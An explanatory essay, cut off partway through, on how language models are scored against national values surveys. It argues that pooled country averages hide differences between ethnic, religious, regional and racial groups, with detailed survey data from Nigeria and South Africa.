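# National averages and value diversity within African and Latin American countries in the evaluation of language models

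## How a language model is scored against a country's survey answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It has learned which words tend to follow which from a very large body of human writing. Some of the questions people ask it have no factual answer, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable, how much religion should matter, or whether a government may ban an organisation that opposes it. To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers usually give it survey questions that interviewers have already asked thousands of people in many countries. They then calculate a country-level score, a number for how close the model's answers are to one country's pooled answers.

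### The surveys

The World Values Survey, which has the longest reach, has run in waves since 1981 and covered over 120 countries, according to Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. An association in Stockholm coordinates it, according to EUI's *World Values Survey*. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* counts 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork due to run through 2026, but recent studies of language models still rely mainly on the seventh. A study that uses the seventh wave to score a model from 2026 therefore compares it with answers people gave four to nine years earlier.

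Afrobarometer is a network of national research partners across Africa that interviews people face to face in the language they choose. Its tenth round, in 2024 and 2025, consisted of 50,961 interviews in 38 countries, and an eleventh is scheduled for 2026 and 2027, according to Afrobarometer's *annual report 2025*. In a typical values question, respondents choose between two statements. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) reports how people chose between the statement that the government should be able to ban organisations that go against its policies and the statement that people should be free to join any organisation they like. In Nigeria, 41% chose the freedom to join and 56% the power to ban, compared with 64% and 32% in South Africa.

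Two surveys do similar work in Latin America. Latinobarómetro, a non-profit corporation in Santiago, Chile, interviews about 20,000 people a year. Its 2026 round reached 19,207 people in 17 countries in May and June. Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents in Brazil and 73% in Argentina support democracy. LAPOP Lab, a research group at Vanderbilt University in the United States, has run the AmericasBarometer since 2004 with probability samples, which are drawn at random from all adults of voting age (LAPOP Lab, *About the AmericasBarometer*). The latest questionnaire (LAPOP, 2025) lists Quechua and Aymara, both widely spoken in Bolivia, among the interview languages. The 2026 round has 25,282 interviews in 21 countries.

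Americas Quarterly (2026) reports that 65% of Latin Americans in that round agreed that democracy, despite its problems, is better than any other form of government. Latinobarómetro put support for democracy in the same year at 52%. CNN Chile's *Ninguna democracia de América Latina está consolidada* (2026) reports that Latinobarómetro also found that 52% would not mind a non-democratic government coming to power if it solved the country's problems. The two surveys cover different countries and word the question differently, so the two support figures do not necessarily conflict. Still, a model that matched one would miss the other by 13 points, so its score depends on which survey is taken to represent the public's view.

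### From questionnaire to score

Developers build a language model in two stages, and both affect its answers to survey questions. In the first stage, the model learns only to predict text. The result is a base model, which may follow a survey question with an answer or with another question, since either could come next on a printed page. In the second stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. The result is a post-trained model, the kind used in chatbots. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) describes the first stage as giving a model a statistical starting point on human opinion, which the second stage then shifts towards the opinions in the preference data. The paper tests eight post-trained models against the seventh wave of the World Values Survey,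 and its procedure illustrates how a country-level score is produced.

They considered 259 questions and kept 144, dropping those that have a factual answer or that only someone with personal experience could answer. Other teams filter differently. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) combined 39 items from the World Values Survey with 24 from a questionnaire developed for comparing workplaces across countries, and included ten ethical questions because countries differ so much on them. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) left out questions about a country's own parties and institutions and about people's neighbourhoods. Each filter makes sense for comparing countries, but together they probably favour questions that apply in many countries over those that people within one country disagree about.

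When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked GPT-4 how important leisure is, with no further instruction, the model sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Researchers therefore often add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated attributes. Country-level studies usually state only nationality, as in "Reply from the perspective of an American person." A Nigerian persona of this kind has no specified religion, ethnic group or home region.

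The wording of the prompt can change the result. In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's average gap from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.336 when the prompt gave the user's country, 0.313 with a persona prompt, and 0.270 when the prompt asked the model to predict how someone from the country would answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average gap was about 0.29 with all three types of prompt. Because a score depends on both the model and the prompt, comparing scores between studies is risky.

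To be scored, a model's text reply has to be converted into a number. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used a prompt that asked for a fixed form of words ending in a number. A program extracted the number, and people coded the replies it couldn't handle, taking the midpoint when a model gave a range and marking refusals as missing. About 93.5% of replies were usable overall, but only 55% of GPT-4's were when the prompt gave it no human perspective to adopt. The question about pride in one's nationality had the fewest usable replies, followed by the question about abortion. This makes divided countries harder to study, because there are fewer data on subjects where people are likely to disagree.

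Even a usable reply is only one answer, whereas a country has an answer distribution, the share of people choosing each option. Researchers have three ways of getting a distribution out of a model:

- They can read option probabilities. Before it writes anything, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and so on can stand in for shares. Many commercial models don't expose these numbers. Work that *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites also found that, for some models, the most probable first piece of text disagreed with the answer the model went on to write more than half the time.
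- They can sample repeatedly, asking the same question many times and counting. The same study ran each prompt up to 12 times, and on average 87% of the replies agreed with the commonest one. A distribution built by counting such replies is far more lopsided than the answers of a divided public.
- They can ask the model to state percentages. Liu and colleagues did this, with five worked examples in the prompt to fix the format. They chose it because an earlier comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) had found it more accurate than the alternatives.

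Stated percentages record the model's estimate of how opinion divides. A model could estimate that split correctly and still give the same side of it to every user who asks for its view. A high score under this method is therefore good evidence that the estimate is accurate, but weak evidence about the answers users would receive.

On the human side, Liu and colleagues counted the people in a country who chose each option and divided by everyone in that country who answered. This is the step at which the differences between groups disappear. By a group I mean people within a country who share an attribute such as ethnicity, religion, race, region, or urban or rural residence. If group *g* makes up a fraction *w* of the population and a fraction *p* of its members agree with a statement, the pooled share who agree is

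pooled share = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

and any number of different values of *p* give the same total. Take two imaginary countries, each with two groups of equal size. In one, half of each group agrees. In the other, 90% of one group agrees and 10% of the other. Both countries pool to 50%, and a model that states "50% agree" gets full marks for both, although in the second country it describes neither group and is wrong about each by 40 points. The Nigerian figures of 41% and 56% are equally silent. They would look the same if every part of Nigeria split that way or if some parts leaned heavily towards freedom and others towards the ban.

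Some studies reduce the survey data further. *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses only each country's mean on each question, and acknowledges that equating culture with country is a "gross simplification". Wedgwood and colleagues use survey weights and keep the full distribution of answers, but they match people by interview language, so their "Kenya" includes only Kenyans who took the interview in English. Kenya is multilingual, and these respondents may not answer as other Kenyans do.

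The remaining steps use only the pooled shares, so they can't recover how each group answered. For each question, Liu and colleagues compute a distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. The distance grows with how far along the answer scale the shares would have to move to match, and they rescale it so that 1 is a perfect match. They then average the scores over all 144 questions with equal weight. If ten of those questions touch on whatever divides a country, and a model loses half a point on each, its average falls by less than 0.04.

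The form of the model's answer also affects its score. Wedgwood and colleagues collected a single response for each question, country and prompt. When a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is at a distance of 0.5 from the public. Some of the gap they report must therefore come from disagreement among people, which no single answer could match.

### What country-level studies have found

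This line of work began with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,489 questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. Durmus and colleagues (2023) then compared models with countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten World Values Survey questions, telling them to answer as an average human being from a given country. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) instead compared models with respondents within Egypt and the United States, using persona prompts that included region, social class and education.

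The more recent studies are larger, though their coverage of Africa and Latin America is uneven.

| Study | Questions | Models | Countries in Africa and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 144 | 8 | Among the 66 countries and regions: Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Egypt, Libya, Tunisia, Bolivia, Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 63 | 10 | Brazil, Egypt |
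| Wedgwood and colleagues | 101 | 4 | Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico |

GPT-5 had the highest average score in Liu and colleagues' study, at 0.8621. DeepSeek-R1's scores by country ranged from 0.8972 for the United States and 0.8948 for Chile down to 0.7881 for Myanmar and 0.7855 for Egypt. The researchers also averaged people's answers across all the countries and scored that world average against each country, as if it were a model. For most countries, the world average came closer than DeepSeek-R1 did, even for Chile, where DeepSeek-R1 had nearly its highest score. DeepSeek-R1's scores for its six best-matched countries were surprisingly similar, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model captures a cross-country average and has little sensitivity to particular countries.

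A set of answers containing nothing specific to a country can still score well for that country. The score also uses only pooled answers, so a model could predict a country's overall answers well and still be badly wrong about groups within it, such as Muslims and Christians in Nigeria, or Aymara speakers in the Bolivian highlands and city dwellers in the lowlands.

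## How much of a country's value variation lies between its groups

Pooling a country's survey answers hides more when its groups differ more. If every ethnic group in Nigeria answered alike, pooling their answers would lose nothing. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) uses values surveys from 76 countries to measure how often people disagree and how much of that disagreement lies between ethnic groups.

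### Two measures of disagreement

Cultural fractionalization (CF) is the chance that two people drawn at random from a country give different answers to a question drawn at random. Suppose a fraction *w*₁ of the country gives the first possible answer to a question, *w*₂ the second, and so on. The chance that both people give the first answer is *w*₁², so the chance that they differ is

CF = 1 − (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + …)

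Desmet and colleagues calculate this for each question and take the average. A question scores 0 if everyone gives the same answer. A yes-or-no question can score at most 0.5, reached when the country splits evenly, and questions with more options can score higher.

The between-group share, or FST, comes from population genetics, where it measures how much genetic variation lies between populations. To apply it to values, Desmet and colleagues calculate CF inside each ethnic group and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. For each question,

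FST = (CF in the whole country − average CF inside the groups) ÷ CF in the whole country

and the country's figure is again the average over all questions. In a short article for general readers, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, illustrate the two ends of the scale with the Amhara and the Oromo of Ethiopia. If two-thirds of each group think children should be obedient, FST is 0, because a person's ethnicity gives no clue to the answer. If all the Amhara think so and none of the Oromo do, FST is 1.

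FST differs between the two imaginary countries, even though both pooled to 50% and have a CF of 0.5. In the country where half of each group agrees, CF within the groups is also 0.5, so FST is 0. In the country where the groups split 90/10 and 10/90, two members of the same group differ with probability 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so FST is (0.5 − 0.18) ÷ 0.5 = 0.64.

An FST that looks negligible can correspond to a difference between groups that any pollster would report. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and has two groups of equal size, FST is the square of the gap between the groups' shares answering yes. A gap of 80 percentage points gives an FST of 0.64, a gap of 20 points gives 0.04, and a gap of 10 points gives 0.01.

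FST also has a known flaw. When a question has more than two possible answers, it can understate how much groups differ. Desmet and colleagues give the example of two equal groups and four answers. Half of one group choose *a* and half choose *b*, while half of the other choose *c* and half choose *d*. Nobody in one group agrees with anybody in the other, yet CF is 0.75 for the country and 0.5 inside each group, so FST is only 0.33. That is about half the figure for the 90/10 groups, who do share answers. Because CF cannot exceed 1, more disagreement inside groups lowers the highest value FST can reach, however different the groups are.

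Longer scales make the problem worse. If one group's answers to a ten-point question are spread evenly over 1 to 5 and the other's over 6 to 10, the groups don't overlap at all, but FST is only 0.11. This is partly because FST ignores the order of the answers, so it treats 5 and 6 as being as different as 1 and 10. If we treat the answers as numbers, 76% of their variance lies between the groups.

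This flaw probably doesn't explain the low figures that Desmet and colleagues report. They also computed an index based on the chi-squared statistic, which compares each group's shares with the country's and doesn't have this flaw. It gives 0.64 for the 90/10 groups and 1 for the groups that share no answers, so it ranks the two cases correctly. Across the 76 countries, this index and FST had a correlation of 0.98. Yes-or-no questions, where the flaw can't arise, had an average FST of 1.25%, much the same as the average for all questions. So FST may badly understate the gap on a particular ten-point question, but the overall average would be low even without the flaw.

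### What surveys in 76 countries show

The data come from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart between 1981 and 2008. On average, two people from the same country gave different answers 53% of the time, with a range from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Only 1.2% of this variation lay between ethnic groups, with the highest share, 5.9%, in India. When Desmet and colleagues treated whole countries as the groups, they found that 7.4% of the world's variation lay between them. This small difference between countries makes it less surprising that the world's average answers came so close to most countries' own in Liu and colleagues' study.

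Ethnically diverse countries did not have more disagreement about values. The correlation between ethnic diversity and value diversity was −0.03.

Yet ethnicity does help to predict answers. For each question in each country, Desmet and colleagues tested whether a person's ethnic group improved the prediction after allowing for age, sex, education and income. About 5% of the tests would have come out positive by chance, but 43% did overall, with rates of 62% in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in Latin America. This is compatible with an FST of 1.2%, because with enough respondents the test will detect even a small difference. Age, sex, education and income explained 2.7% of the variation in people's answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%, so all five together still predict a person's answers poorly.

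The appendix gives figures for three of the four countries of most interest here. The fourth, Bolivia, is not among the 76 countries, but it appears in a separate analysis of Latinobarómetro data.

| | Nigeria | South Africa | Brazil | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random people answer differently | 49.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% | – |
| The same for two people of one ethnic group (approximate) | 49.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% | – |
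| Between-group share (FST) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% | – |
| Questions ethnicity helps to predict, World Values Survey | 84% | 88% | 11% | – |
| The same, regional survey (Afrobarometer 2008 or Latinobarómetro 2007–2010) | 91% | 88% | 24% | 45% |

The second row is calculated from the first and third by removing the between-group share from the chance of disagreement. Two Nigerians from the same ethnic group disagree almost as often as two Nigerians picked at random. The same is true in South Africa, where ethnicity matters more, and in Brazil, where it matters less. Bolivia's 45% is well above the Latinobarómetro average of 33%, so ethnic differences in values are unusually common there by Latin American standards, though the test doesn't show how large they are.

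Nigeria's FST is a little below the 76-country average, which is odd for a country where two random people have a 77% chance of belonging to different ethnic groups. The survey's coding of ethnicity may partly explain this. The World Values Survey data sort Nigerians into five groups, while Afrobarometer recorded 31, and merging groups can only lower FST. The Brazilian groups are racial categories, so comparing Brazil with Nigeria means comparing different kinds of group. The data are also old. A Nigerian who was 20 in the last of these surveys is now at least 38, and the figures exclude anyone who has grown up since.

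Even a small between-group share can matter a great deal. Desmet and colleagues found more civil war in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more. When the chi-squared index was one standard deviation higher, the probability of being in a civil war was 2.2 percentage points higher, from a base of about 14%. Ethnic diversity alone had no clear effect, and overall disagreement about values went with less war, if anything. The published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), also reports that public goods provision is worse where the overlap is greater.

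The causation could run the other way. The wars date from 1945 to 1999 and the surveys from 1981 to 2008, so some wars may have pushed groups' values apart before anyone measured them. Desmet and colleagues tried to address this by repeating the analysis with only the questions whose level of disagreement had stayed stable, and again with only respondents born before 1950. The result held both times, which makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

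### Why African groups cluster by nation

Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021), in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, asked instead which groups resemble each other. They used Afrobarometer data on 85 ethnolinguistic groups in 25 countries, with at least 100 respondents from each group. The items covered gender equality, homosexuality, xenophobia, submission to authority and the role of religion in society, all subjects on which societies tend to differ a lot.

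Minkov and colleagues then used hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins similar groups into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones, to form a tree. Colonial borders cut through many African peoples, but groups still clustered with others from their own country. The Yoruba of Nigeria and the Yoruba of Benin did not form a cluster, and neither did the Ewe of Ghana and the Ewe of Togo. Only three of the 85 groups stayed outside their national cluster under every method the researchers used.

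The clustering of groups by country supports comparing models with countries. If the groups in a country had more in common with groups elsewhere than with each other, a national average would be close to meaningless. But clustering depends on relative distance, so groups that cluster together can still differ considerably. If two groups in one country are 20 points apart on a question and every foreign group is at least 30 points from both, the two will cluster together despite the 20-point gap.

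The method also uses only each group's average for each item, so it cannot measure disagreement within a group. Suppose everyone in one group answers 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale, in equal numbers, while half of another group answers 1 and half answers 10. Both groups average 5.5, so a cluster analysis would treat them as identical on that item. The national clusters that Minkov and colleagues call "very homogeneous" are therefore made up of groups with similar averages, and the people in them may still disagree widely.

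The gaps between a country's groups were wider in poorer countries. Their typical size correlated at −0.54 with income per person and at 0.64 with the percentage of men working in agriculture. Minkov and colleagues conclude that economic development makes the groups within a nation more alike. That may be right, but the correlations compare different countries and don't follow any country as it grows richer. The pattern itself looks solid, since Desmet and colleagues also found that FST was higher in poorer countries, using a different survey and method. It suggests that a national average will tend to describe ethnic groups less well in Africa's poorer countries than in its richer ones.

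### Whether nations are cultural units

These results bear on an old dispute in cross-cultural psychology. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed data on students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Schwartz (2014), in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, went further and argued that culture can't consist of values that the members of a society share, because values vary much more within countries than between them. He proposed defining culture as a system of norms that underlies and justifies how the society functions, whatever its individual members value.

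Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), by contrast, defend nations as real cultural units. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) cites work that attributes only 2% of the variation between people to culture, and other work, including that of Akaliyski and colleagues, that attributes as much as 36% to it in some areas of life.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate individuals from averages. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement, FST is 0.04, so 96% of the variation is within the countries. If you guess a stranger's answer from their nationality, you will be right 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. But if you interview 1,000 people chosen at random in each country, you will almost never get the two countries in the wrong order, because individual differences cancel out in an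 average. Fischer and Schwartz are therefore right that nationality is a poor guide to a person's values, while Akaliyski and colleagues are right that it is an excellent guide to a national average.

Country-level scores pool people's answers, which makes nations look most distinct. Chatbot users are individuals, so the Fischer and Schwartz result is the relevant one for them.

The share of variation that lies between countries also depends on the subject. Palikot and colleagues calculated this share for 243 items from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which they analysed in 59 countries. It averaged 31% for items on sexuality and 26% for items on religion, but only 9% for items on science and technology. These figures are higher than the 7.4% reported by Desmet and colleagues, probably in part because the two teams used different measures. Still, at least half of the variation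 in every item lay within countries.

### Religion, region and residence

Values within a country seem to vary with religion as well as ethnicity. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, applied a version of FST to 243,118 World Values Survey respondents in 88 countries. People with the same religion and level of religious commitment had more similar values than people who differed on these, both within and across countries. This remained true when the researchers left out explicitly religious values. Nonreligious people in different countries also resembled each other. But the country a person lived in predicted their values better than their religion did.

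White and colleagues measured distances between religious groups, so we can't use their result to work out what share of the disagreement in Nigeria, for example, lies between Muslims and Christians, or compare it with the 1.2% for ethnicity. It does suggest that religious affiliation alone isn't enough to describe a person's values, because a devout and a lapsed member of the same church may differ widely. *Religion and global cultural diversity*, by Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues, supports this. In data on 640,110 people from 117 countries, the importance people gave to religion varied between countries five to ten times as much as the importance they gave to family, politics or work. A large part of this variation came from how religious people were, whatever their tradition. Religious values also varied the most between districts.

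Regional divisions may have the most serious consequences. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* covers more than 260,000 people in 95 countries from 2005 to 2022, and compares six ways of dividing a population: region, ethnicity, religion, education, income and social class. The researchers ran 54,600 versions of their statistical model to check that no single choice drove the result. Only cultural distance between regions consistently predicted more corruption, weaker democracy, lower social mobility and a greater risk of civil conflict. Distance between ethnic groups mostly did not predict these problems.

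That last finding is hard to reconcile with Desmet and colleagues, who found more civil war where ethnicity and values overlapped. The difference may arise because ethnic groups often live in different regions, so an analysis that includes ethnicity but not region picks up some of the effect of region. The regional study deserves more weight on this point because it also uses newer data and tests many more specifications. If it is right, a survey that records ethnicity but not where people live could miss the most important division.

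None of these studies gives the share of value variation that lies between urban and rural residents. The six divisions in the regional study do not include urban or rural residence, and a regional figure cannot stand in for it because most regions contain both towns and countryside.

### What an average over many questions can hide

On the available evidence, a national average leaves out far more disagreement between individuals than between ethnic groups. If a model predicted that every Nigerian would give the most common Nigerian answer to each question, it would be wrong about a great many people. Predicting the most common answer in each person's ethnic group instead would probably help only a little on most questions.

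But FST is an average over many questions, so it can be low even when groups are very far apart on a few of them. For example, an imaginary country with two equal groups could have Nigeria's FST of 0.0103 on 150 yes-or-no questions that each split the population evenly if the groups were about 10 points apart on every question. It could have the same FST if they were 60 points apart on three questions and less than 6 points apart on the other 147. In the second case, three questions would account for about 70% of the between-group variation, which the average alone would not show.

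Breaking the figures down by subject helps a little. In Desmet and colleagues' data, FST averages 1.7% for questions on national identity and 1.4% for religion and morals, compared with 1.1% for politics and society. But these categories are broad. The politics category contains 59 questions, on topics ranging from trust in the police to whether competition is harmful, so one very divisive question would barely move its average.

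Small changes to a question can also affect how much groups differ. *A New Way to Look at the Data*, which argues that human groups are mostly alike, gives an example against its own thesis. People of many religions would probably give similar answers about whether it is appropriate to burn a religion's holy scriptures. Their answers might be much less alike if the question were whether someone who did so should face corporal or capital punishment.

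The figures may also leave out the most divisive questions. Desmet and colleagues wanted to compare countries, so they sensibly dropped 74 questions about circumstances specific to one country and calculated FST only from questions asked in at least 50 countries. These rules would exclude a question about how to share oil revenue between Nigeria's states, or about autonomy for Bolivia's lowlands. The 1.2% is an estimate for questions that make sense almost everywhere, and it may well be too low for the ones that people in a particular country argue about.

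## Where values divide in Nigeria, South Africa, Bolivia and Brazil

An average over 150 questions can hide a question that splits a country in two. We can find such questions only by taking each country separately and comparing each group's answers with the national figure.

### Nigeria

Nigeria has about 237 million people and more than 250 ethnic groups. *Demographics*, part of a country profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), puts Muslims at 56.1% of the population and Christians at 43.4%, with Muslims living mainly in the north and Christians mainly in the south. The three main ethnic groups are the Hausa-Fulani in the north, who are mostly Muslim, the Igbo in the south-east, who are mostly Christian, and the Yoruba in the south-west, who include large numbers of both. Figures on religion and ethnicity are estimates, because the last two censuses, in 1991 and 2006, did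 not ask about either.

In the first five months of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 41,503 adults in 35 countries outside the United States. It asked Nigerians whether their country could be both a Muslim state and a democracy. According to Pew's *What role should religion play in Muslim- and Jewish-majority countries?*, 40% said it could and 55% said it could not. Among Muslims, 55% said it could, compared with 31% of Christians. The national figure therefore understates the share of Muslims who said it could by 15 points and overstates the share of Christians by 9.

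*Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (Silver, Evans and colleagues, 2025) breaks down by religion the answers to the same survey's questions about scripture and the law.

| Pew survey, Nigeria, 2024 | All | Muslims | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria can be both a Muslim state and a democracy | 40% | 55% | 31% |
| The Quran should have a great deal of influence on the law | about 33% | 59% | 17% |
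| The Bible should have a great deal of influence on the law | about 41% | 36% | 44% |
| Sharia should be the official law for Muslims | – | 76% | – |

The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the group figures and the mix of religions that the first row implies. To get 40% overall from 55% of Muslims and 31% of Christians, Muslims must make up about 38% of the people counted. Rounding could put their share anywhere from a third to 42%, but not at 56%. The shortfall may be partly because the survey covers only adults, and Nigeria's Muslims are younger on average than its Christians. If Muslims were 56% of the sample and everyone answered as before, the first figure would rise from 40% to between 44% and 45%, and the Bible's lead over the Quran would disappear, with each at about 40%. A model's score against the national figures therefore depends partly on an estimate of how many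 Nigerians are Muslim.

The pollsters asked only Muslims about sharia, or Islamic law, so there is no national or Christian figure. Among Muslims, 51% were strongly in favour and 25% somewhat in favour. This combined support is 21 points higher than the share of Muslims who think Nigeria can be both Muslim and democratic. The two results are compatible because the sharia question concerned law for Muslims alone, and a Muslim can want that without wanting a Muslim state. Twelve northern states brought sharia into their criminal law around 2000, so the question is also less hypothetical than it may sound to an outsider.

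Nigerian Muslims and Christians are only eight points apart on whether the Bible should have a great deal of influence on the law. More than a third of Muslims think it should, while only 17% of Christians think the same of the Quran. Muslims are more willing than Christians to have religion in the law, including someone else's religion, so the division isn't simply between two groups that each favour their own book. Muslims are also more likely to think that each book already has a great deal of influence on Nigerian law. For the Quran, 40% of Muslims and 12% of Christians think so, compared with 24% and 15% for the Bible.

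Nigerians agree more about religion's general value. Silver and colleagues report that 89% think it mostly helps society. With so few dissenters, neither group can be far from the national figure. Even if all the dissenters were Muslim, and Muslims made up 38% of the sample, 71% of Muslims would still think religion helps.

Two national figures can also match because groups within the country hold opposite views. In Nigeria, 49% said that being a Christian is very important to being truly Nigerian, and 48% said the same of being a Muslim. In every country where the samples were large enough to check, followers of a religion were more likely than other people to call it very important to national identity. The two Nigerian figures therefore come partly from different people, and their similarity need not mean that individuals rate the two religions equally.

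### What the Yoruba can show

A gap in values between Nigeria's Muslims and Christians isn't necessarily caused by religion. Most Hausa-Fulani are northern and Muslim, and most Igbo are south-eastern and Christian, so differences between these ethnic groups, or between north and south, will also appear as differences between Muslims and Christians. The north and south differ in poverty, schooling and recent history.

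Comparing Yoruba Muslims and Christians can separate the effect of religion from that of ethnicity and region, because the two groups share a language, a region and often a family. If religion produces the gap, Yoruba Muslims should answer like Hausa-Fulani Muslims and unlike Yoruba Christians. If ethnicity or region produces it, Yoruba Muslims and Christians should answer alike. Both could easily contribute. Suppose 60% of Hausa-Fulani Muslims, 45% of Yoruba Muslims and 40% of Yoruba Christians agreed with a statement. Religion would then account for 5 points of the 20-point difference between Hausa-Fulani Muslims and Yoruba Christians, and ethnicity and region for the other 15.

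These percentages are invented, because Pew publishes its figures by religion, not ethnicity. The political scientist David Laitin, who lived among the Yoruba around 1980, found that Muslims and Christians had not formed opposing political camps, and that loyalty to an ancestral town mattered more in politics. If that still holds, the national gap of 24 points probably overstates the effect of religion alone. But Laitin studied political allegiance, and views on scripture and the law may follow religion more closely.

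The comparison also can't separate ethnicity from region, because the Hausa-Fulani and the Yoruba differ in both. Comparing groups within the Middle Belt, the mixed zone between north and south, would help, since groups such as the mostly Christian Tiv and the mostly Muslim Nupe live in the same part of the country.

Ethnicity matters to many Nigerians. In Afrobarometer's 2024/2025 round, 23% said they felt more attached to their ethnic group than to Nigeria, or attached only to their ethnic group. The average across 33 African countries was 14%, and only South Africa was higher than Nigeria.

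### South Africa

South Africans and pollsters still use the racial categories of apartheid, the system of segregation that ended with the 1994 election. Afrobarometer interviewed 1,600 adults in South Africa in June and July 2025. Visser (2026) reports in *South Africans embrace ethnic identity, distrust other ethnic groups* that 80% called themselves Black or African, 8% white, 7% Coloured (the usual South African term for people of mixed ancestry) and 5% Asian. The largest ethnic groups among Black respondents were the Zulu (33%) and the Xhosa (22%).

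The South African Reconciliation Barometer followed a few weeks later with 2,006 interviews. The Institute for Justice and Reconciliation in Cape Town has run this survey since 2003. Lefko-Everett (2025), in *SA Reconciliation Barometer*, gives results by race for many of its questions. The table combines the two surveys with a 2026 poll by the Institute of Race Relations (IRR), a think tank that campaigns against race-based policy.

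| Question | Source | All | Black | Coloured | Indian/Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racially representative workforce should be a national priority | Lefko-Everett | 82% | 82% | 84% | 83% | 77% |
| Apartheid was a crime against humanity | Lefko-Everett | 82% | 84% | 78% | 82% | 65% |
| It is still important to support victims of apartheid abuses | Lefko-Everett | 76% | 77% | 75% | 70% | 67% |
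| I trust people from other ethnic groups somewhat or a lot | Visser | 31% | 32% | 44% | 8% | 17% |
| The government treats my ethnic group unfairly, at least sometimes | Visser | 44% | 40% | 75% | 52% | 47% |
| The state should stop using race categories to allocate jobs and business | IRR | 70% | 64% | 85% | 74% | 97% |

The national figure is never more than 6 points from the Black figure, because four in five South Africans are Black. It can be much further from the figures for other groups: it is 31 points below the Coloured figure on unfair treatment and 23 points above the Asian figure on trust. The Asian figure comes from only 67 people, but even a large error would leave a gap. A model that matched South Africa's averages would therefore describe the Black majority well but could be badly wrong about every minority.

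The unfair-treatment question is also harder to interpret because respondents were answering about their own group. A Coloured respondent who answers "always" is talking about Coloured people, and a Zulu respondent about Zulus. A third of Coloured respondents answered "always", compared with 3% to 5% of respondents of other races. The pooled 44% is the share of South Africans who have a grievance, but it doesn't show which group each grievance concerns.

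South Africans of different races disagree less about goals than about how to achieve them. Large majorities of every race want a representative workforce. Yet 76% of Lefko-Everett's respondents thought that hiring and promotion should depend strictly on merit, and 54% thought that Black Economic Empowerment, the government's main policy for redistributing jobs and ownership, had gone far enough and should end. The think tank found that most people in every racial group opposed the use of race categories, with opposition ranging from a clear majority to near-unanimity. Its question referred to "apartheid-era race categories", which probably made them harder to defend. But 67% of respondents to the Reconciliation Barometer's more neutral question agreed that using race categories does more harm than good, so the wording can't explain the whole result.

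A third survey, the South African Social Attitudes Survey, includes five questions on redress for the past. *Generation by generation South Africans are rethinking restitution*, from the country's Human Sciences Research Council, combines them into an index of support for restitution from 0 to 100. In 2025 Black adults scored 63 and white adults scored 46, up 18 points for white adults since 2016. The published national mean of 57 doesn't fit the other figures, so it is not safe to score a model against. All four generations scored at least 57 and three of them scored 60 or 61, so the mean should be higher. For it to be 57, Coloured and Indian adults would have to average about 24, less than white adults did in 2016. The racial gap and the upward trend are probably real, as they agree with the Reconciliation Barometer's finding that white respondents are the least inclined to support apartheid's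 victims.

Views here also differ by age, and those of the youngest adults have changed the most. In 2016, 67% of people born from 1996 onwards wanted the country to put its past behind it and stop talking about restitution. By 2025, 44% did.

#### Language, province and income

Divisions by language differ from divisions by race. In the Reconciliation Barometer, 70% of people felt that their language received the respect it deserves. The share was highest among Sepedi speakers, at 87%. It was 76% among English speakers, 62% among Afrikaans speakers and 60% among Zulu speakers, the country's largest language group. Most Afrikaans speakers are Coloured or white, but their answers were closer to those of Zulu speakers, nearly all of whom are Black, than to those of English speakers, many of whom are white. Some smaller language groups have too few respondents for their figures to be reliable.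 For example, the share among Swazi speakers apparently fell from 98% to 45% in two years.

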